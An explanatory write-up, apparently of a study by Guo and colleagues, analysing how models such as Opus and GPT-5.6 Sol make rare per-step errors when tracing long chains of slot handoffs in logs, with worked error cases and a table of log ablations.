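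Opus got the 210 most recent steps of this chain right. The trace was at S08 when it reached line 514, whose cycle is S06, S11, S14, S08. The contents of S08 had come from S14, so Opus should have continued from S14, but it continued from S08.

Before line 514, S08 held a different file, which the handoff moved to S06. From then on, Opus followed the wrong history. It ended at S16 and answered P7085, but the correct trace ends at S11 and gives P4052. A single misread cycle was enough to make the answer wrong, because nothing later in the trace would reveal the mistake.

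### How small an error rate is enough

The 210 correct steps covered the log from line 2048 back to line 514. At the same rate, tracing the whole log takes about 280 steps. If Opus has the same chance of getting each step right, its accuracy on completed answers implies

$$p = \left(\frac{18}{31}\right)^{1/280} \approx 0.998$$

One mistake in about 500 steps would explain why it was wrong 42% of the time. If GPT-5.6 Sol also traces backwards, as its two published errors suggest, its nine correct answers out of 40 correspond to one mistake in about 190 steps. These estimates are rough because the number of steps varies between logs and some steps are harder than others, but they show that a model can be very reliable at each step and still fail on most long chains.

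They also help with interpreting the wrong answers. The queried slot changed contents about 280 times and there were only 16 items, so nearly every item must have been in it at some point. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been there earlier, but in these logs such a match is weak evidence of the cause of an error, including whether Opus returned an outdated value. P7085, for example, left S01 shortly before the end, at line 2044, but the written trace shows that Opus arrived at it through the mistake at line 514.

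### Operations that don't matter

Guo and colleagues also changed four trial logs to find out what made them difficult. Sol had answered all four incorrectly.

| Change to the log | Sol's correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 |
| Cancel every handoff | 4 of 4 |
| State the correct contents before the last 512 handoffs | 4 of 4 |
| Delete the handoffs that don't affect the answer | 4 of 4 |
| Keep those handoffs in the text but cancel them | 4 of 4 |

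When the researchers cancelled every handoff, the log stayed the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. The third row is consistent with a constant chance of error per handoff. With a quarter of the handoffs left to trace, Sol's accuracy should be about 0.225 to the power of ¼, or 69%, and four correct answers in a row would happen about a quarter of the time.

The last two rows are more informative because the whole chain leading to the answer was still there, and Sol followed it correctly. Part of the difficulty must therefore be finding the next relevant handoff among the many others that take effect. The estimate of one mistake in 190 steps covers both this search and reading the cycle itself. The sample is small, but the researchers began a larger version of the last two tests, and all 18 answers they received before their credit ran out were correct.

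Another change made the relevant line harder to recognise by leaving some handoffs pending until a later line confirmed them. Opus answered correctly on 12 of 17 such logs, each 1,024 lines long. When the same handoffs were written in full on the lines where they took effect, it answered correctly on 16 of 17. Opus got five logs wrong only in the first version and one wrong only in the second, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.22).

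One error shows why delayed handoffs might be harder. Line 876 described a pending handoff involving slots S09 and S14. Line 1007 confirmed it by number only, which moved P7238 from S09 to S14. Opus stated that no later operation had affected S14 and answered P7888, which had left the slot at line 848. Finding the last line that names S14 isn't enough, because line 1007 changes the slot's contents without naming it.
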